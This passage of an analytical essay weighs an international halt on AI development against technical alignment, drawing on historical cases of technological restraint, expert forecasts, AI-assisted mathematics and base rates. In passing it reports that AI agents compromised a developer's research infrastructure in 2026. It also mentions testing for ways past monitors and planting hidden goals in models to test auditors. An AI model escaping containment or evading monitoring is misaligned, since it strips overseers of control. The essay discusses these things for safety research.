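The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful case, and the easiest. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. CFCs were useful and profitable, but chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes, so restraint cost them little. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Cheating was also hard to hide for long because CFCs, unlike computation, leave a trace in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions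 of one CFC had been rising for several years. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

### Temptation or indifference?

The table codes each case by the same questions. Some entries are rough judgments.

| Case | Did the technology work? | Could the actor capture the gain? | Who had to refrain? | Could others see breaches? | How long did restraint last? | Main cause |
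|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | Unproven | Only a small share | Mainly large countries | Yes, at full scale | Since the 1960s, now weakening | Scientists' taboo; blocked experiments |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Partly; much of the gain was public health | Each country alone | Yes | Decades in the US and Italy | Protest, accidents, regulation |
| COVID-19 challenge trials | Probably | Hardly | Vaccine makers and ethics boards | Yes | About a year | Medical ethics; fear of blame |
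| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes, though many states saw little military need | Dozens of states | Often, with intelligence work | Decades, with ten exceptions | Cost, alliances, pressure, norms |
| Biological weapons | Partly | Doubtful for states with nuclear weapons | All states | Poorly | In the US since 1969; the Soviet Union cheated from the start | Low military value, norms, treaty |
| CFCs (Montreal Protocol) | Yes | Yes, but substitutes paid too | Nearly all producers | Yes, from air samples | Since 1987, with some cheating | Substitutes and clear science |

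In the three cases AI Impacts studied, the world gave up a great deal, but the people making the decision mostly did not. Korzekwa calls the uncertainty over who could capture the value "the biggest reason for doubt" about whether the cases show strong resistance to temptation, and he cannot say whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. He also warns that his writing is somewhat more confident than his beliefs.

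Maas concedes something similar about motives. In some of his cases, people seem to have stopped because they thought the technology was unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and in others because of political instability or infighting. He finds genuine concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only "a few cases". He replies to the sceptics that people tend to decide in hindsight that an abandoned technology could never have worked. That surely happens, but we can't tell from his reply which of his cases it happened in.

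The objection rules out many of the cases, but not all. Germany closed reactors that were running well, and South Africa dismantled bombs it had already built. But the collections contain no case in which restraint held for decades despite everything that makes AI difficult: a working technology, a very large gain for whoever gets it first, and rivals close behind. Sweden may come closest, since it gave up pursuing the bomb while within range of a nuclear-armed Soviet Union, but its leaders had concluded that a few bombs might make the country less safe. A government that came to believe the same about superintelligence might also stop, though the Swedish case offers much less hope of restraining one that still expects to win.

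### What AI shares with these cases

AI shares two important features with the successful cases. Only a few actors can train the most capable models, and they need big, conspicuous facilities. Korzekwa expected the lessons of nuclear power to apply better to AI if this turned out to be true. Even then, he pointed out, a reactor under construction soon becomes obvious, while a data centre training an AI may look just like one updating a search engine. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes inspections meant to tell such uses apart.

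AI lacks other helpful features, but they could appear. Nuclear regulators and ethics boards could refuse permission without losing any profit. AI has few such gatekeepers, although some bills before the US Congress would create one. An accident might also change opinion quickly, as Fukushima did in Germany, although nobody there had died. Korzekwa cautions that such reactions are hard to steer. Much of the public took Chernobyl as an argument against having any reactors, when it was a good argument for making them safer.

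AI lacks the features that contributed most to restraint in several of these cases. The taboo on geoengineering held while the field was tiny, and one eminent scientist was enough to break it. AI research already employs many people who have built careers on it. Maas adds that restraint was easier when a technology had a long, uncertain path to completion with nothing to sell along the way, or when one institution controlled it. AI companies sell each model while they work on the next. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* made the same contrast with nuclear power, arguing that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later. Korzekwa also expected the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering.

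It is also unclear whether limits on using AI would slow its development, as limits on building reactors slowed the development of nuclear power. Developers can learn a lot by training and testing models they never release. A commenter on *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations* therefore found drug development a closer comparison, since its regulators control research as well as the final product. Ethics boards can control research very effectively, but they oversee researchers who need patients, hospitals and a good professional reputation, and a secret AI project could manage without any of these.

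### When one breach is enough

Most of the successes were partial, and for most of these technologies that was good enough. To someone worried about nuclear waste, two power plants are about twice as bad as one, so preventing half of the plants prevents about half of the harm. The spread of nuclear weapons is similar up to a point, since nine nuclear-armed states are dangerous but 25 would probably be worse.

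Korzekwa's most serious reason for pessimism is that AI may not work this way. If a single powerful system could endanger the whole world, restraint as successful as the kind that stopped nuclear power would still be inadequate. Suppose that ten developers could build such a system, and that each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping to a halt for as long as it lasts. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten comply is

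0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

To reach 90 per cent, each developer would have to be about 99 per cent reliable. With power plants, 95 per cent compliance would have removed nearly all the risk.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because a breach might fail. Other countries might discover a secret project and shut it down before it finished, though nobody managed to do this with Biopreparat in almost two decades. Imperfect restraint can also gain time, which is what most advocates of a halt want. Slowing the spread of nuclear weapons was useful even though it didn't stop North Korea from building them.

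The technical route would also require every developer of dangerous AI to adopt an alignment method. But developers who trust a method have a selfish reason to use it, because they don't want to lose control of their own systems.

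## The record of hard technical problems

Calling alignment intractable is a forecast about a technical problem, and experts have made many such forecasts. Some called a goal hopeless only years, or even weeks, before someone achieved it, while others promised results within a decade or two that still haven't arrived. How quickly people could try something, see it fail and try again predicted success better than the experts' confidence did. That speed matters even more now, because AI has accelerated research most where a computer can check the answer.

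### Problems that gave way

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good grounds, because physicists split nuclei by firing particles at them, nearly all the particles missed, and the apparatus used far more energy than the few hits released. The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of a way round the problem. If a nucleus struck by one neutron released two, the reaction could keep itself going. Szilard didn't know which element would do this, but in December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium. On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

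Rutherford was right about the methods he knew, but he wrongly assumed that nobody would find others. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this mistake by limiting their claim about alignment to methods like today's, but a discovery like fission could make that claim irrelevant. Even the people closest to a discovery can underrate it. In 1939, after news of fission arrived from Berlin, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent.

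Fermi's reactor also had to work properly the first time, because it stood under the stands of a sports field in the middle of a city. His team had already built about thirty smaller piles of uranium and graphite, none of which could sustain a reaction. They used these to measure how many new neutrons each neutron led to on average. A reaction sustains itself once this number reaches 1, so they could calculate how big the final pile had to be and approach that size one layer at a time.

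The astronomer Simon Newcomb based his doubts about powered flight on geometry. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its wing area by four but its weight by eight. Newcomb concluded that a machine big enough to carry a person would probably need some new metal or new force, and in October 1903 he suggested that flight might be one of the problems people could never solve. The Wright brothers flew eight weeks later. Newcomb's geometry was correct, but he couldn't determine from it the size at which flight became impossible, and engines were getting lighter.

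Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years. That autumn the brothers built a small wind tunnel, tested about 200 wing shapes, and found that the published figures they had used were unreliable. The next year they made hundreds of glides over soft sand, where a crash usually damaged the glider without killing the pilot.

Of these cases, the Moon landing had the most accurate expert forecast. In April 1961 the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun told the White House that a crash programme could land a crew in 1967 or 1968. Kennedy announced the goal in May, and the landing came in July 1969. The inventor Lee de Forest had said in 1957 that no such voyage would ever happen, although engineers already had the physics they needed. Newton's mechanics covers the journey, and the basic equation of rocket flight dates from 1903. NASA could find most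 faults on test stands or in uncrewed flights. A fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in January 1967, but crews were flying in a redesigned spacecraft by October 1968.

### Problems that outlasted the forecasts

At a United Nations conference in 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Fusion joins light nuclei, as in the Sun, and the hydrogen bomb had already shown that people could cause it. But physicists did not know how to confine a gas at millions of degrees. In January 1958 the head of Britain's programme said he was 90 per cent certain that its ZETA machine had achieved fusion, but the British withdrew the claim a few months later.

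In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the experiment used far more energy than it released, and no fusion plant yet sells electricity.

Lack of money partly explains fusion's slow progress. In 1976, American planners set out five levels of funding for fusion. They expected the highest to produce a demonstration reactor by 1990 and the lowest never to produce one. Actual spending eventually fell below the lowest level. The 1990 forecast may well have been too optimistic, but nobody tested it by funding the program at the level it assumed.

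HIV vaccine research was well funded, at almost $1 billion a year by Yaqub's figure. In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. In 1997 President Clinton set a target of ten years for an AIDS vaccine and invoked Kennedy's promise about the Moon. No country has licensed one yet. Scientists had identified the virus by 1984, but people almost never clear the infection on their own, so vaccine designers have had no natural recovery to copy.

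Learning from failed HIV vaccines was slow and expensive because an efficacy trial takes thousands of volunteers and several years. Researchers stopped one trial in 2007 because the vaccine didn't work and might have made some volunteers more vulnerable to infection. The best result, from a trial in Thailand reported in 2009, was a 31 per cent reduction in infections.

Drug researchers have solved much of the problem of HIV prevention without developing a vaccine. In a trial reported in 2024, none of the 2,134 young women who received twice-yearly injections of the drug lenacapavir caught HIV. Someone who had looked only at vaccine research would have missed this progress. Similarly, engineers might reduce the danger from AI by containing and monitoring systems that they can't fully align.

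| Problem | State of the science at the time of the forecast | Learning from failure | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear chain reaction | Fission still unknown | Quick and safe, with small piles | 9 years from Rutherford's remark; 4 from the discovery of fission |
| Powered flight | Incomplete, with misleading data on wings | Quick and cheap, with gliders and a wind tunnel | 4 years from the Wrights' first experiments |
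| Moon landing | Basic physics complete | Expensive, but mostly possible before risking a crew | 8 years from Kennedy's decision |
| Fusion power | Fusion understood, hot gases not | Possible, but large machines take years to build | Unfinished after 71 years |
| HIV vaccine | Virus identified, means of protection unknown | Slow, with trials on thousands of people | Unfinished after 42 years |

NASA benefited from having complete science, but Fermi succeeded in 1942 even though the science was incomplete in 1933. The quality of feedback, which Nelson emphasised, distinguishes the successes from the failures better than the completeness of the science does. It doesn't fully explain the results, since Weinberg's desalination forecast failed because of cost and politics. Five cases chosen for contrast also can't establish a rule.

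Alignment researchers can test current models even more cheaply than the Wrights tested wings. But they have no equivalent of the number Fermi measured on a small, safe system to predict when a larger one would sustain a chain reaction.

### How often open problems give way

People remember Rutherford and Newcomb partly because they were so wrong, while sceptics who were right about perpetual-motion machines get less attention. Starting from a list that includes problems nobody solved is a better way to find out how often hard problems get solved.

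For AI Impacts, Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, used conjectures that Wikipedia mentions. The group collected them in 2014, recorded when mathematicians had posed and resolved each one, and updated the list in 2020. It then used a method from medical statistics that also counts the unsolved cases, much as a study of survival counts patients who are still alive when it ends. The results fit a simple curve:

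share still open after t years = 2^(−t ÷ 117)

Half the conjectures were still open after 117 years, and at this rate mathematicians resolve about 6 per cent of open conjectures in a decade. The curve also implies that a conjecture that has been open for a century is as likely to be resolved next year as one posed last week, so a long history of failure is not by itself a reason to give up on a conjecture.

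Bergal notes that people may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved, so the sample could make conjectures look easier than they are. But especially hard conjectures may also become more famous, which would have the opposite effect. She suggests the figure as a starting point for open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that they resemble problems in mathematics. If alignment were one such problem and had to be solved within ten years, the chance of success would be about 6 per cent.

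Algorithms are closer to engineering. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) covers 113 families of algorithms, collected from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. A family contains all the exact methods for one task, such as sorting a list. The paper counts a new method as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grows more slowly with the size of the problem.

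About half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average because a far faster method replaced one whose running time grew exponentially. One example is arranging items in a search tree so that a computer can find them as quickly as possible. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth found one whose time grows with the cube of the number of items, and that same year two other researchers reduced it to roughly n × log n. For a thousand items, the obvious method is impossible to run, Knuth's takes about a billion steps, and the later one takes about ten thousand.

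Progress on algorithms therefore came in large, rare jumps, whereas computer chips improved fairly smoothly. Someone looking at the search-tree problem in 1970 would have seen no trend to extrapolate. But for half of the families, a forecast of little or no progress would have been right.

Not every algorithm family that has stopped improving should count as a failure. Sherry and Thompson point out that some may already have the best possible algorithm, while others may have attracted little attention. People can also easily mistake a lack of progress for a limit on what is possible, as computer scientists did with the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

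### How AI changed the rates in 2026

All of these figures describe problems that people worked on without much help from AI. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled an 80-year-old question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, according to OpenAI's *Milestone* page. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to December. That is more than mathematicians had resolved between 1992 and 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

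At AI Impacts' historical rate, about 0.3 out of 100 problems would be resolved in six months. If 32 per cent were resolved every six months, the half-life would be about 11 months instead of 117 years. The comparison is rough because the lists of problems are different, and the pace may slow as AI runs out of the problems that suit it best. But no plausible correction would bring the two rates close together.

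Success stories alone would be poor evidence of this change. When OpenAI announced in the summer that a model had solved ten problems for less than $2,000 each, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that nobody knew how many others it had spent $2,000 on without success. For OpenAI's much larger release on 6 October, the number of problems attempted is available. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, including full solutions to 63 per cent of those. OpenAI later withdrew three proofs, and fourteen others needed repairs.

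The model fully solved roughly 6 per cent of the problems it tried, about the share of famous conjectures that people would solve in ten years at the historical rate. It did not produce even a partial result on more than 90 per cent of them. The average result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

AI did more than search for counterexamples, the one kind of result that might need little insight. Only 21 per cent of the results in OpenAI's release were counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

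Expert intuition was about as wrong as it had been in 1933. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns a function that determines how regularly prime numbers are spaced. It states that all the function's zeros within a certain strip lie on the strip's middle line. Nobody had excluded zeros from any part of the strip except a narrowing sliver at the edges until a result in OpenAI's October release excluded them from a quarter of it. One mathematician wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had considered such a result "complete science fiction". Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the whole hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models.

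In *The Mathocalypse*, however, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected people to find some eventually. Proofs about software are useful much sooner.

### Proofs about software

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property, instead of testing it on examples. It used to be laborious. Proving that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its specification took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

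The Russian technology site OpenNET describes how it worked. Developers of these libraries already had test programs that feed the libraries huge numbers of odd inputs and look for crashes. The researchers automatically turned each test into a precise statement that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program fail with a memory error. Claude then had to prove each statement. The proofs ran to about 180 million lines, and while writing them Claude found hundreds of bugs that the ordinary tests had missed.

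Comparing 123 libraries with 20 person-years exaggerates the gain. A program without memory errors can still do the wrong thing, whereas seL4's proofs cover what the kernel does. Even so, a kind of work that almost nobody had the resources to do has become practical for ordinary software.

As proofs get easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the hard part. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a formal-verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to specification and to choosing the right assumptions. Claude's task was easier in this respect because almost everyone agrees that a program shouldn't crash. Even seL4's developers warn that users may expect things of the kernel that its proofs don't cover.

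This difficulty is extreme in alignment, because alignment lacks the judge of harmful outputs that Melo and colleagues' filter would need. But AI can probably prove properties of the ordinary software around a model, such as the program that confines it to a test environment. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Verified software would make some such escapes much harder, whether or not the model was aligned.

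### How far the gains carry over to alignment

Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because finding an answer can be very hard while checking it is easy. Epoch AI chose every problem in its *FrontierMath* collection so that a program could check the solutions. One of the open problems asks for a 668 by 668 grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer could check a proposed grid almost instantly.

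Some alignment research has this form, such as proving guarantees like Nayebi's or looking for ways past a monitoring system. Much of the rest is more like an experiment whose result people have to interpret. Alignment researchers may also have to retest a training method on every new generation of models, whereas a mathematical proof holds permanently.

The best figures on how AI handles everyday research come from OpenAI. According to its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company's agents finished 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March, without human intervention. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

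These numbers don't isolate the improvement in the agents, because researchers may have changed what they asked agents to do, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) relays. They are also weak evidence about tasks where success is hard to recognise, because OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), measured success only on tasks with a known outcome. Excluding the uncertain cases is reasonable, but it probably removes many of the tasks that resemble the hardest parts of alignment.

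*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a different test, aimed at exactly those tasks. Agents received the central question from each of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a tiny sample, and agents are improving quickly. But *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also concludes, from early evidence in a separate evaluation, that AI cannot yet do so.

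If AI speeds up only part of the work, the rest soon limits the whole. Suppose that half of alignment research has answers that a computer can check and that AI makes this half ten times faster. The whole then takes

0.5 ÷ 10 + 0.5 = 55%

of the original time, so progress less than doubles. If nine-tenths of the work is checkable, the figure is 19 per cent, and progress is about five times faster. Nobody knows the true share, and faster progress on it won't be enough if the rest includes whether methods will still work on superintelligence.

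AI also speeds up the research that makes AI more dangerous. If alignment needs twelve years and superintelligence is six years away, tripling the speed of both means that alignment needs four years and superintelligence is two years away. Capabilities research may speed up even more than alignment research, since developers can score a new model on benchmarks automatically. OpenAI hopes an automated researcher could help solve alignment but admits that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

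OpenAI can partly compensate by moving effort into safety. EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety and alignment at the company, measured in workweeks, rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracked. OpenAI attributed the increase to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of a security incident in July, so it reflected managers' decisions as much as automation.

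The events of 2026 justify more optimism about the technical route than the old half-life of 117 years would, but how much more depends on how far researchers can make alignment checkable. One way is to plant a hidden goal in a model and see whether an auditor who doesn't know about it can find it. The researchers know the right answer, so AI systems can practise on thousands of such models and learn from every failure. Researchers can't yet check whether a goal that arises by accident in a much more capable model would be as easy to find as a planted one.

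## Base rates and the choice of comparison group

People cite base rates to argue that one route to AI safety is more promising than the other. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred within a group of past cases, called the reference class. For example, 21 of the 31 countries that explored nuclear weapons never acquired them, and half of a list of famous conjectures were still open after 117 years. Base rates can correct wishful thinking, but they depend on which cases are included, and several defensible reference classes for AI have very different rates.

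### Forecasting from past projects

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed this kind of forecasting in the late 1970s. People usually plan a project by imagining its steps, so they overlook most of what could go wrong. Kahneman and Tversky suggested starting instead from how a group of similar past projects turned out, then adjusting for the details of the new case only as far as good evidence supports.

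Kahneman's favourite example of ignoring base rates was his own mistake. In the 1970s he joined a team writing a textbook on decision-making for Israeli schools. The members guessed that they needed another year and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert, whose own guess had been about two years, recalled that about 40 per cent of those teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took another eight years to finish the book.

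Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of planning, turned the idea into a working method. In 2002 he and two colleagues compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Rail projects cost 45 per cent more than forecast on average, bridges and tunnels 34 per cent more, and roads 20 per cent more. Britain's transport department soon began telling planners to add a margin based on past overruns. A rail project needed an extra 40 per cent to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 57 per cent to have an 80 per cent chance. If engineers estimated £100 million for a new line, a government that wanted the 80 per cent chance would set aside £157 million, without having to predict what would go wrong.

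Base rates help forecast the cost of a railway because many railways have been built, they are fairly similar, and their costs are all measured in money. Nobody has a similarly large set of past attempts to halt a technology like AI, or to align something smarter than people.

### One case, many classes

Even with plenty of data, a forecaster has to decide which cases count as similar. Suppose a sixty-year-old woman smokes and runs marathons. Women, smokers and marathon runners die at different rates, so her chance of reaching eighty seems to depend on which group the forecaster compares her with. Women who both smoke and run marathons resemble her more closely, but there are far fewer of them, and adding enough detail would leave her as the only member of the group.

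Choosing a comparison group raises the reference class problem, which philosophers usually treat as an objection to frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies. The other main accounts of probability have their own versions of the problem, as Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007). These include the account on which a probability is someone's degree of belief, so calling a forecast a personal estimate doesn't avoid the problem.

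*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem of choosing a comparison group when forecasters make many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. An insurer with a million customers, for example, can find out which ways of grouping them best predicted deaths. Nobody can do that for a worldwide halt to AI development, which would be the first of its kind.

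### The evidence that treaties fail

The broadest comparison group for an AI agreement is all international treaties, and the evidence on them is discouraging. In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first systematic review of whether treaties work, in *PNAS*. According to Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, the team gathered all 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties among more than two countries and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. The studies measured things as different as child labour and trade flows, so the team converted the outcomes to a common statistical scale.

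Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall, and some may have done harm. Child labour rose in studies of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, but fell in studies of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

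Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only treaty design feature that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties also seemed to achieve less when more countries negotiated them, perhaps because negotiators weakened the terms to get everyone to agree.

This study doesn't give a base rate for treaty success, though people easily read one into it. Its pooled results show whether outcomes improved on average, not what share of treaties succeeded. The environmental site Earth.Org, in *Lessons for COP30*, describes it as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, most of which failed, but 250,000 is roughly the number of treaties that exist, and researchers have evaluated very few of them. Poirier and Hoffman also say that some treaties without a measurable effect may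 simply lack rigorous studies.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does well on two of these points, because it provides for sanctions and would begin with a bargain between two countries. But it relies heavily on inspections, a form of oversight, which seems to count against it.

That last inference is weak, because the comparison of design features pooled security treaties with four other kinds. A government that breaks a human rights treaty mostly harms its own citizens, and other governments lose little by ignoring the breach, whereas a country that breaks an arms control treaty threatens the other members, who have a strong reason to respond if they find out. Inspections could therefore matter a great deal in arms control even if oversight achieves little elsewhere.

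### Arms control as the comparison

Arms control is a closer match, but rivals have seldom reached agreements. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or less than one a year worldwide. That makes them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. We can't calculate a success rate from this count, because nobody has counted the times rivals could have made an agreement but didn't.

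*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes the rarity to a trade-off in monitoring. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help the other side win a war. If no level of access is both revealing enough and safe enough, no deal is possible, even one that would benefit both sides. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in Cold War negotiations and in the inspections of Iraq after the Gulf War. The three arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

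Intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 100,000 chips without inspections, as they could a battleship. The trade-off between verification and secrecy gets worse when inspectors ask for a developer's code and data, as they would under the draft treaty for medium-sized training runs. A treaty under which inspectors only counted chips and measured power use would expose less, so its chances may be better than the history of intrusive inspections suggests.

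Narrowing the class further makes the outlook worse. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* examines 22 agreements since the First World War and looks for combinations of conditions that go with success or failure. Agreements were more likely to fail when they limited the national arsenals of rival great powers, or when such rivals handed none of the work to an outside body. An AI halt led by the United States and China would fit the first description. It would partly fit the second, because the draft creates an inspectorate but the two powers would at first control its executive council. The evidence is thin, though, because the study's four conditions can combine in 16 ways, which leaves an average of fewer than two agreements for each combination.

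The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives a much more hopeful figure. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compared members of the treaty with otherwise similar non-members. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year and a member 1.14 per cent, according to *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. If those chances stayed the same for ten years, about half of the non-members would pursue nuclear weapons at some point, compared with 11 per cent of the members. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* adds that only North Korea withdrew in the treaty's first 50 years, and that no country produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards.

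It is uncertain how much of this the treaty caused, because countries chose whether to join. Some members never wanted the bomb and gave up nothing by signing, while others may have wanted it and given it up under pressure. Researchers can't reliably tell the two groups apart, because a country that wanted the bomb has good reason to pretend it didn't. Of 13 statistical studies, six found that proliferation was less common among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to account for self-selection by matching countries partly on how likely they were to join. CSIS considers their estimate the most credible so far and notes that hidden differences between the countries would have to be quite large to reverse it.

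### How the answer changes with the class

| Class for an AI agreement | What the record shows | Main problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| All treaties | No measurable effect in five of six policy areas | Most don't limit something that rivals fear |
| Arms control | About 225 agreements in three centuries | No count of failed or missed opportunities |
| Limits on rival great powers' arsenals in Europe | More likely to fail | Very few cases |
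| Membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1.14% of members a year pursue the bomb, against 6.65% of non-members | Many members never wanted it |
| States that explored nuclear weapons | 21 of 31 never acquired them | AI developers are far past exploring |
| States that launched a nuclear weapons programme | 7 of 17 never acquired them | War or inspections stopped some of them |
| Limits on profitable civilian technologies | Some long-lasting successes, but no rate | Researchers looked for successes |

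The last row is the least useful for forecasting, although it may be the closest to AI commercially. Earth.Org credits the Montreal Protocol with phasing out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, but to calculate a base rate we would need a list of profitable technologies that somebody had a serious reason to limit, including all those that nobody managed to limit.

The rows also measure different things. Vaynman's count measures whether rivals sign anything, while the figures for the Non-Proliferation Treaty measure how countries behave once they have joined. Someone could accept the encouraging figure for members and still think it very unlikely that the United States and China would sign.

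Alignment is just as hard to classify. One possible comparison group is safety engineering, where aviation is the great success. According to the statistician Arnold Barnett, passengers on commercial flights had about a one in 350,000 chance of being killed per boarding in 1968–77, and one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Risk fell almost fortyfold, although nobody proved that aircraft were safe. But much of what engineers learned about making flying safer came from crashes, and AI developers couldn't learn that way if the first serious failure were irreversible.

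The base rate for solving open scientific problems was much lower until 2026, when AI helped mathematicians resolve famous ones roughly a hundred times as fast as before. A base rate is a reliable guide only if the process producing the outcomes stays roughly the same, and here it didn't. The base rate for the social route could also become unreliable if AI made verification much easier, or if an accident changed what governments wanted.

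Computer security is the most discouraging reference class, and in one way the most relevant, because intelligent attackers search for flaws. Software companies have worked on it for decades, yet the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities grew by more than 40,000 entries in 2024. The success rate is close to zero if success means a large system with no exploitable flaws, but high if it means that people can usually use a bank's website without losing their money.

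People who favor either route can choose comparisons that make it look easier. The technical route looks easier if they compare alignment with aviation and a halt with limits on great powers' arsenals, while the social route looks easier if they compare alignment with computer security and a halt with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each of these four comparisons is reasonable on its own. They are good evidence against saying that treaties never restrain anyone or that engineers never make dangerous systems safe, but they can't establish which route is easier.

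### Restraint leaves few records

A reference class can also mislead because some of its members are missing. In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas argues that this makes restraint look rarer than it is. People remember dangerous weapons and failed arms control treaties better than weapons that nobody built. Some governments may have considered a technology and dropped it without leaving a public record. In other cases, nobody today would guess that the technology was once a serious option.

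An invented example shows how large this selection effect could be. Suppose that there were 100 tempting technologies, and that people held back from 20 and built the other 80. Records survive for 25 per cent of those they held back from and 90 per cent of those they built. Historians would then know of

- 20 × 25% = 5 cases of restraint, and
- 80 × 90% = 72 cases of building.

They would find restraint in 5 of 77 cases, or about 6.5 per cent, when the true rate was 20 per cent. They could correct the error if they knew how often each kind of case left a record. The recorded odds of restraint are 5 to 72. Cases of building are 90 ÷ 25 = 3.6 times as likely to leave a record, so multiplying the recorded odds by 3.6 gives the true odds of 1 to 4. In reality nobody knows these survival rates, so Maas's argument implies that the records understate restraint, but not by how much.

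The opposite error is to count a technology as resisted when people dropped it because it didn't work. If the example also included 40 such failures, and a quarter of them left records, a historian who mistook those ten for restraint would find 15 cases in 87, or 17 per cent, which is nearly right by accident. With 80 failures, the historian would find 25 in 97, or 26 per cent, which is too high. People also make the reverse mistake, described by Maas, of dismissing real restraint as technical failure. The only way to tell the two apart is to study what the people involved believed when they stopped.

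Lost records can have the opposite effect on the technical route, making it look more successful than it is. Suppose researchers attempted 100 hard problems and solved 20, and that records survive for 90 per cent of the solved problems and 25 per cent of the rest. A historian would find 18 solutions among 38 known attempts, a success rate of 47 per cent. The technical route would then look seven times as successful as the social route, even though the true rate is 20 per cent on both and the records are equally incomplete. This happens because technical success produces something people can see, while successful restraint does not. Lists of problems that include the unsolved ones, such as Bergal's list of conjectures, avoid much of this error, but nobody seems to have an equally good list for restraint.

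### The "outside view"

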